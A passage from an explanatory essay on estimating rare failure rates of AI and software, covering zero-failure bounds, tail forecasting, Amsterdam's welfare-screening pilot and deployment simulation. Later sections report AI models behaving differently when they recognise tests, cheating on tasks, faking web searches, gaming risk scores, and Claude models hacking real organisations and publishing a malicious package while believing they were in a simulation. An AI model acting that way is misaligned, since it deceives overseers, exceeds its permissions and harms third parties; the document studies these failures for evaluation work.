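| 30,000 | 20 | 32 | 42 |

A gate that requires 30,000 cases without a failure will also reject good software. Software with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing. The network could run a larger test and permit a few failures, but it has to set the number of cases and the number of permitted failures in advance. If testers keep adding cases until the bound is low enough, they no longer have 95% confidence in it.

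The 95% means that software whose failure rate is exactly at the bound would fail at least once in 95% of such tests. People often misread it as a 95% chance that this software's failure rate is below the bound. To calculate that chance, the network needs a prior, a judgement made before the test about how likely each failure rate is. For example, suppose the network thinks the software fails on either 1 patient in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000. If it gave the worse rate a 10% chance before the test, 3,000 cases without a failure reduce that to 0.6%. If it gave the worse rate a 50% chance, the same result reduces that to about 5%.

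*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for putting all the available information into the prior, and warns that cautious upper bounds can lead to bad decisions later. If nurses misrank 100 urgent patients a year, a manager who compares that with the software's upper bound of 200 will keep the nurses, even if the software's most plausible number is far lower. This is a fair criticism of treating a bound as an estimate. But a prior is someone's opinion, and in a deployment decision it may be the vendor's. A bound at least doesn't depend on how much anyone trusted the software beforehand.

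The bound depends on how the testers ran the test. If they made the 3,000 cases by writing 30 versions of each of 100 patient records, and the versions of a record pass or fail together, they have in effect tested only 100 cases. The bound is then 3%, or 6,000 patients a year. The testers also have to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects when they read that a drug had none. If the hospital's doctors catch only 60% of wrong ranks, the bound rises from 200 patients a year to 333. And the tested patients have to resemble future patients, which they may stop doing as the population changes.

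### The miles needed to show that a car is safe

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, did this calculation for driverless cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The report asked how far the cars would have to drive without causing a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse. Its formula is the rule of three before the approximation:

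n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, calculates how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that their fatality rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The formula is n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where n is the number of miles, C is the confidence level and R is the probability of driving one mile without a death. At 95% confidence, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. When the report was published, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

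That is the minimum, because it assumes nobody dies. If the cars killed people at the human rate and the developer wanted to measure that rate to within 20%, it would need to observe (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. This would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show, before the cars went on sale, that their death rate was low enough.

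In a message to an engineering mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher objects that this treats the car as if nobody knew anything about it except its mileage. Nobody would build one without many precautions, so the more realistic question is how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. The researcher accepts, however, that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after the driving depends heavily on confidence before it. The earlier argument about priors matters more here, because a developer with a few million miles has little besides prior confidence to support a claim about deaths.

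### Weighting the hard cases

Testers who choose hard cases find failures faster, but the failure rate on those cases is not the rate the hospital will see. To get an overall rate, they have to weight each group of patients by how common it is:

overall rate = sum over all groups of (share of patients in the group × failure rate in the group)

Suppose 1% of the network's patients are hard cases, such as confused patients with missing readings, and the software fails on 30 of the 1,000 hard cases in a stress test, or 3%. Hard cases then add 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.03% to the overall failure rate. That is 60 patients a year, three times the limit, not counting any failures among the other 99%. Unless the testers weight each type of case by how common it is among patients, the result depends on the mix of cases they tested. If they added 9,000 ordinary cases with no failures, they would report 30 failures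 in 10,000, or 0.3%, which is ten times too high.

The weights can be wrong too. If hard cases make up 2% of patients, the 60 becomes 120. The 3% is also wrong if the invented hard cases are harder or easier than real ones.

Grouping can save a lot of testing. Only urgent patients can suffer this failure, so if one patient in ten is urgent, 3,000 urgent cases without a failure give the same bound as 30,000 mixed ones. But somebody has to pick the urgent patients out of the records. If that person overlooks the ones who seemed well on arrival, the sample will leave out the patients the software is most likely to misrank.

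Deliberate attacks may have no stable weight, because attackers repeat whatever works. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red-teaming does not supply the weights either.

OpenAI keeps sets of hard prompts, on which earlier models misbehaved, and has used them in launch decisions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) examines how well these prompts predicted what happened after release. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the unsafe share of answers to the hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real conversations fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies. In 13 comparisons where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the hard prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7, about as often as chance.

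The researchers instead took a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model, deleted its reply from each and had the new model write one. Such a sample contains easy and hard cases in their natural proportions. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), this method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 comparisons, and the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

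The method also badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many, apparently because the simulated environment differed from the real one. On average, the GPT-5.4 forecasts did not beat the simple assumption that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They beat that assumption mainly for behaviours whose rates changed substantially. The rule of three also limits what a random sample can show, and OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

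### Oversampling failures and correcting for it

To estimate how often rarer failures occur, testers can deliberately make the system fail more often and then correct for the increase, a method called importance sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered the internal activity of language models to make harmful answers more likely. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the normal model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that the altered model is 100 times as likely to write counts as one hundredth of a failure.

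One method estimates the probability of rare failures by sampling from an altered version of the model. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, for which ordinary sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many samples. The estimate will usually be too low if the altered model rarely produces some kind of failure that the normal model does. Each estimate also applies to only one request, and small, innocent rewordings of a request changed the estimate by orders of magnitude. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital's vendor may refuse to give.

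Eshra and colleagues estimate the rate of rare failures using only the system's answers. Their method generates random prompts, keeps the ones with the worst results, makes variations on those, and repeats the selection. If it keeps the worst tenth twice and 30% of the final group fail, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. They tested the method on 12 language models, looking for extremely long answers in all of them and endless repetition in ten. The estimate applies only to the artificial mixture of prompts that the method starts from, and they warn against reading it as a forecast of real use.

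### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

All these methods estimate the rate of a failure that the testers already know how to recognise. The network may also want to know how much risk comes from failure modes that have not turned up yet. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives an approximate answer:

probability that the next case shows an unseen type of failure ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / n

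The share of cases whose type of failure appeared only once is a reasonable guess at the chance that the next case will reveal a new type. Any of the n cases could have come last, and the last case would have surprised the testers only if no other case had shown the same type of failure.

Suppose the testers record every type of failure in 3,000 cases, including minor ones, and find six types that occurred once each. The estimate is 6/3,000, or 0.2%, so about 400 patients a year would meet a type of failure that the tests never showed. Fixing the six observed failures does not reduce this number, because it covers only failures that the tests did not find. The estimate does not measure severity, so most of these failures might be harmless.

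The estimate needs a random sample of realistic cases. Red-teamers tend to return to a weak spot once they find it, so few types of failure appear only once in their results and the estimate comes out too low. The estimate also depends on how finely the testers sort failures. If they file "missing blood pressure" and "missing temperature" together under "missing reading", two types seen once each become one type seen twice, and the estimate drops. Undiscovered types may remain even when the estimate is zero, just as a system with no failures in a test may still have a failure rate above zero.

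Williams and colleagues calculated a different limit, on how common any single unseen type could be. They assumed that there were at most ten new types and that their audit would catch every one that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A type that occurs in 0.00286% of conversations, or about 1 in 35,000, would appear 20 times on average in such a sample, and has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With up to ten types, the chance of missing any that are at least this common is at most 5%. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new type. However, ten types just below the limit could together affect almost 0.03% of conversations, and the only evidence that the audit catches new types is that it would have caught one fairly common behaviour in an earlier model.

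### How small risks add up

If case i has a probability p_i of failure and the cases are independent, the probability of at least one failure in n cases is:

1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

At the hospital's limit of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one misranked urgent patient is about 5% on a day with 550 patients, 32% in a week, and practically 100% in a year. The network accepted this risk when it set its limit. For a failure that must never happen, such as a chatbot giving a terrorist working instructions for a weapon, the relevant measure is the chance that it happens even once.

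The cases are not always independent. If a server fault misranks everybody who arrives in the same hour, failures come in clusters. The formula then overstates the chance of any failure in a year but understates the chance of 20 at once.

The most widely used systems handle more requests than their developers can test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a chatbot that is likely to comply with a dangerous request on one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, and a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100. According to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), behaviour that developers never observed is likely to become prominent once enough people use a model.

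### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test with no failures can still contain near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these to forecast failures in a much larger deployment. The forecast is based on each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refused once might still get a harmful answer one time in a thousand.

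The forecast, which they call the Gumbel-tail method, has four steps.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in the test.
2. Convert it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the point where that share is 1/n, for a deployment of n queries, and convert the score there back into a probability.

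For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, 1 in 100 scores above −2.0 and 1 in 1,000 scores above −1.5, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of 0.06% and 1.1%. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.5 to the score. The forecast is therefore that a deployment of 100,000 queries will include about one that scores above −0.5, a probability of 19%, even though no query in the test had a probability above about 1%.

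Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers also use to predict floods, gives a reason to expect a straight line. The highest values in large samples tend to follow one of three families of curves, and for one of them, the Gumbel, the tail of this graph is nearly straight. Jones and colleagues have only an informal argument that language models belong to this family, so the case for the method depends mainly on whether its forecasts come true.

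The forecasting method was tested on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, using four Anthropic models that newer ones have since overtaken. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, which is the dangerous kind of error because it makes a model look safer than it is. The simpler log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low in 72% of cases.

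The average error was less reassuring, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same set of forecasts, the forecasts outside the factor of ten must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Larger tests improved the forecasts, and when Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

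To save computing time, most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many different words. A smaller experiment counted any reply that contained a key ingredient or step. In some cases, no test query worked more than half the time, but a deployment query did. The method predicted this in 75% of those cases.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, using the formula for the probability of at least one failure. This risk could be high even when no single query was likely to cause a failure, so removing only the worst queries would not necessarily make a system safe.

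### What later work has added

The forecast assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source and that attackers do not adapt to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum identify two ways it can fail even if both assumptions are true. The line may bend beyond the tested range, which can make the forecast too high or too low. Or the deployment may contain a rare and dangerous kind of query that happened not to appear in the test, which makes the forecast too low.

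In an example built to include prompts that a test would usually miss, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, so the line fitted to the test results described only the milder prompts. The problem also appeared with real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took conversations marked as toxic from a public collection and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

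This seems to contradict Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were more often too high. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis can explain both results. Chance variation among the few highest scores usually makes forecasts too high, but a tail that bends the wrong way or a missing kind of query can outweigh this and make them too low. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries on a topic by giving a model the same instructions, and such queries probably vary less than those of real users. A developer should therefore trust the 34% figure less when its users' queries vary more than its test queries.

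Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until its worst failures lie close to the forecast line. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60 and also made the worst failures less likely. They have tried it only on models far smaller than frontier ones. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

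Other researchers have improved the measurements that go into the forecast. Angell and colleagues based the forecast on their importance-sampling estimates, which cover any answer a grader judges harmful rather than one chosen sentence. They could then predict both average and worst-case harm on new requests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another way to measure very small elicitation probabilities, which could also be used in the forecast.

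The hospital's software may give the same patient the same rank every time. Each elicitation probability would then be either 0 or 1, with no tail to extend. Schwarzer and Niekum show that other measures of closeness to failure can replace these probabilities. If the software calculates an urgency score before it assigns a rank, the testers could record how close each urgent patient's score came to the cutoff. Nobody appears to have tested forecasts from such measures on triage software. The network could therefore use them to decide where to look next, but would still need the 30,000 clean cases to show that its limit holds.

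## Why results change between the test and real use

If there are no failures in 30,000 test cases, the resulting upper bound on the failure rate applies to the software, patients and staff in that test. If any of them change before launch, the bound may no longer hold. Amsterdam tested a welfare system with unusual care, but the results reversed once the system handled live applications.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

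In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, software meant to replace caseworkers' first review of each new welfare application. Caseworkers send suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of investigations.

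The software calculated a risk score from 15 features of each application, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes.

The model's training data consisted of 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists that analysed the code and test results, found two weaknesses in this data. The labels depended partly on caseworkers' subjective judgement of what deserved an investigation. Also, more than half of the cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in their ordinary work.

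The city then ran a shadow test, in which a system runs on real cases but its output affects no one. The model scored applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged. It wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

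The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they replace people with software. Unlike the model's errors, the caseworkers' errors fell more often on women and Dutch nationals. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers.

To correct this bias, the developers reweighted the training data, which means they changed how much each past case counted when the model learned. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. They did the opposite for applications that had not deserved investigation. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The developers did not try to correct any other bias, including the one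 against men.

From June to August 2023, the city ran a pilot, a limited deployment in which the model's output affected people. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. The number of investigations rose, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to need investigating than those caseworkers used to pick.

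The project's staff wanted about another 12 months to refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, who headed social affairs for the city, ended the pilot in late November 2023. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to using its caseworkers, although the shadow test had shown that they had their own bias against women and Dutch nationals.

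### Why fairness measures conflict

Saying that a model "wrongly flags" one group more often can mean several things. Amsterdam used the false positive share, which is the proportion of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. Lighthouse Reports compared it with three other measures. These are the results for the original model, before the reweighting.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
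|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged applicants, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged applicants, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged applicants, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model's results were worse for non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures, but its false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

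Better engineering could not have made all four measures equal. Let r be the share of a group's applications that really need investigating. Only the other applications can produce wrong flags, so the false positive share equals (1 − r) × the false positive rate. It also equals the share flagged × the false discovery rate. Putting the two together gives:

share flagged = (1 − r) × false positive rate / false discovery rate

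If r differs between two groups, at least one of the other three quantities must differ too, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. In the data behind the table, r is about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others.

Amsterdam's measure involves the same conflict. Suppose 10% of applications in one group need investigating and 20% in another, and the model wrongly flags 8% of all applications in each group. The model is fair by the city's measure, but an applicant who doesn't need investigating has an 8.9% chance of being flagged in the first group and a 10% chance in the second.

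The city chose this measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency. That choice is defensible, but it depends on a value judgement that testing can't settle. r is also uncertain, because it comes from caseworkers' decisions. If they had been stricter with one group, more of that group's applications would seem to need investigating.

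The formula rules out equality on every measure at once, but a badly built model could still improve on several of them. The formula therefore does not support Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing bias by one measure always increases it by another. In Amsterdam, though, there was a trade-off. The reweighting narrowed the gap in the false positive rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants but substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate. It also increased the model's bias against full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

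### What is known about the reversal

There were probably too many investigations because the cut-off was too low for live applications, as Lighthouse Reports concluded from the pattern of errors. The training data may explain why the cut-off was too low.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the score worked as a probability, that half of the training cases needed investigating and that 7% of live applications did. In the training data, 56 of every 100 applications with a score of 0.56 needed investigating and 44 did not. Among live applications, those that need no investigation are about 13.3 times as common as those that do, so for every 56 applications with this score that need investigating, about 585 do not. A live application with a score of 0.56 therefore has only a 9% chance of needing investigation. The city could have corrected this by raising the cut-off.

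Nobody has established why the bias reversed, but there are several possible causes.

- **Different applicants.** The people who applied in the summer of 2023 may have differed from those who applied in 2021 and early 2022, during the pandemic.
- **A repair fitted to old cases.** Neither Lighthouse Reports nor the Pulitzer Center mentions a second shadow test on new applications after the reweighting. If the developers judged the repair on the cases that had exposed the bias, they may have corrected for accidents of those cases.
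- **Chance.** If the model wrongly flagged 10% of 1,600 applicants, and half the applicants were women, a 22% gap would mean 88 women and 72 men. A model that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, in almost one pilot in five.
- **Different human judgements.** In the shadow test, the experts' findings had no consequences. In the pilot, staff decided what would happen to real applicants whom the software had already labelled suspicious.

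The city expected that staff might trust the software too much. *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes training and written instructions to prevent this, but does not report whether they worked.

The pilot's design makes it harder to choose between these explanations. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The accounts may differ because of the plan in the city's register, under which an investigator checked each application the model flagged but no caseworker independently screened every application. Without independent screening, the city could not tell whether the model had become less accurate or the new applications were harder for anyone to judge. The city also failed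 to reproduce some of its own earlier results when Lighthouse Reports asked it to rerun the analysis.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. He also thought it wrong to judge people with such predictions at all, an objection that would have remained even if the pilot had succeeded. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, was uneasy about stopping the pilot because that also meant choosing the caseworkers' process, which had a known bias.

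### Changes to the system and to the people around it

A shadow test can use the right population but the wrong version of a system. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a safeguard that passes some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Most evaluators reached the model through its programming interface, where the safeguard refused those requests unless the developer turned on this fallback.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that evaluators had to decide whether to measure Fable 5 alone or the product with its refusals and fallbacks. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Either method can be useful, but a buyer needs to know which one produced the score.

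A product can also change after launch while keeping its name. In their OpenAI study of models' real conversations, Williams and colleagues tracked the weekly rates of various kinds of misbehaviour. For the median kind, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. Updates to the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its models and changes in what users ask may explain some of this variation. A rate measured before deployment may therefore be out of date within months, even if nobody replaces the model.

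Developers who repair a system usually know which test it failed. If they adjust it until it passes that test, the pass is weaker evidence than a pass on the first try. Developers can hide some cases from whoever makes the repair and use them only for the final check. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

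People can also change how they behave around the system. If the hospital network shadow-tests its ranking software, the nurses do not see the ranks, so they work as before. The test can measure how often the software is wrong, but not whether nurses on a busy night will stop checking it or whether patients will learn which symptoms move them up the queue. These changes begin only when the output affects someone, so the network would also need a pilot in which a doctor reviews every patient the software ranks as non-urgent.

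### Models that recognise a test

A language model may detect that it is being tested and respond differently, whereas a model that scores welfare applications calculates the same score for an application whether or not anyone is testing it.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify which transcripts of its own work came from tests. It correctly labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of ordinary tests, and wrongly labeled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests. Its reasoning mostly cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py.

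A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. In one group of alignment tests of whether a model would scheme against its developers, GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested for alignment in 27% of transcripts, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Researchers found no such reasoning in tests of ability, such as mathematics problems.

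A model that can tell tests from real use does not necessarily behave differently in them. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (its published report on the model's tests), Anthropic found that the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

By November the company was reporting higher figures for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. An automated investigator examined the model's internal activity during safety audits, and a second program scored how much awareness of the test had shaped what the model did. The score was high enough to link that awareness to a specific choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card does not report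 whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot correct the audit results for this effect.

An experiment on the related model Claude Fable 5.2 gives one estimate of the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another blogger, peralice (2026), used a task that tempts a model to cheat by taking a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely changed the cheating rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from one task and a few days' work. If it holds more widely, telling Fable 5.2 that it is being tested could lead a test to understate its cheating about fivefold.

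Recognising a test does not always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests and in similar real work. During long tasks, the models came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six made the right decision less often in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what the test was for.

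Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models were told. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions for the true purpose and a false one. This may explain why peralice's single line affected Fable 5.2 so much, since the line mentioned both a test and what the test measured. The difference could also come from the models, because Fable 5.1 hardly reacted to the same words. In either case, a developer cannot correct test scores by assuming that models always behave better when they know they are being tested.

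### Models that mistook the real world for a test

In 2026 several Claude models made the opposite mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, describes four incidents in which models broke into real organisations' computers during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The prompts described each exercise as a simulation without internet access, but an outside company that built the exercises had left the connection open. The prompts also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

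In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic at first gave such statements considerable weight. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September the company had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards the simulation explanation, despite considerable evidence against it.

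To find out how much the appearance of a test affected the models' behavior, Anthropic restarted them from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence about whether the environment was real. Stronger evidence that it was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Claude Opus 4.7, which was involved in another incident, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In the reruns, it took some action against the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing a long-established business barely changed this rate, to 67%. A banner forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. For Opus 4.7, a test with clearly stated permissions would therefore have missed the problem, however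 realistic its simulated internet.

Anthropic's checks before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution among the permitted targets. It has since built such exercises and made them a standard part of its testing. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

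These percentages are hard to apply to the real world. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake, and in the new exercise it was right to do so. The program running the exercise was also set up to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions more detailed than the broad comparison between models.

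Training may partly explain why results change. Models do much of their training in simulated environments, so Anthropic suspects they may lean towards assuming a simulation when they are unsure. Training on thousands of artificial tasks may therefore teach a model that surprising events are probably artificial too.

The other incidents of that summer had different causes. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment, whereas Anthropic's exercises were never isolated. In a separate case reported by the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In its September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low" instead of "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

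### Replaying real conversations

If models can recognise artificial tests, developers can test them on real material. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, the method that Williams and colleagues used to forecast rates of misbehaviour, is the closest thing a chatbot has to a shadow test. The unreleased model writes new replies, which no user sees, in a random sample of past conversations stripped of identifying information. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model grades them for each known kind to produce the forecasts. After release, that model grades real replies in the same way to check the forecasts.

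The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, coding sessions and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not apply to those uses.

The simulation method largely solves the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% for real ones.

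OpenAI's reported 92% accuracy in predicting the direction of change comes from the 12 out of 13 comparisons mentioned earlier. With so few comparisons, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to almost 100%. The 13 also include only cases where the real change was large, which a developer can identify only after release. Across all 27 comparisons, the method predicted the direction correctly in 20 (74%), compared with 16 (59%) for OpenAI's sets of hard prompts. The 74% figure is more relevant to a release decision because it does not depend on knowing the outcome.

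Nine of the 13 comparisons come from releases that OpenAI analysed afterwards. The researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the results only for GPT-5.4. They registered forecasts in March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and replaced those forecasts in April, when the model was already public. They had still not looked at the outcomes, so they could not have fitted the new forecasts to them. However, the published forecasts are not the ones OpenAI would have had on the day of the release.

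To find where the errors came from, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors, including the forecast that was too low by a factor of 21. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI regards this as good news because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict how users will change.

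The environment is hardest to copy when a model uses tools. An agent that edits files and searches the web may take hundreds of actions, each depending on the results of earlier ones. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so the researchers used a second model to simulate the tools' responses.

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave a third model pairs of continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a record of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This raised the third model's error rate to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

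Outside auditors do not have OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. The researchers tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. When the researchers used the forecasts to compare two models on one kind of misbehaviour, they identified the better model 64% of the time. This could help an auditor decide what to examine more closely, but it is too unreliable for deciding whether to release a model.

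Several limits would remain even with perfect data. The graders detect deception partly by reading a model's written reasoning, which will stop working if future models hide their intentions or reason without writing. Very rare failures are unlikely to appear in any sample of practical size. The method also simulates only one reply at a time, so it does not show how a user would respond to the new model over a long conversation. Most importantly, the replayed messages come from people using an older model. If the new model can do something the older one could not, the old conversations will contain few requests for it, and the simulation will reveal little about what happens when people start to ask.

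## How failures are turned into risk ratings

After the tests, the hospital network has a list of failure modes that are hard to compare. Its stress testers have measured how often the software misranks patients who have no blood pressure reading. One of its red-teamers got into the system with a stolen password, but nobody knows how often a criminal would try the same thing. A risk rating puts both findings on one scale so reviewers can judge which is worse.

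### From a finding to a rating

Reviewers first describe the failure mode, such as the software treating an empty blood pressure field as a normal reading and ranking an urgent patient as non-urgent. They then estimate how many people this would hurt. With invented figures, the estimate might run as follows:

1. The network sees 20,000 urgent patients a year. If 1 in 20 has no reading, the failure could affect 1,000 of them. This is the exposure.
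2. In tests, the software misranked 3 of 100 such patients, so it would misrank about 30 a year.
3. In rehearsals, nurses noticed half of these mistakes, which leaves 15.
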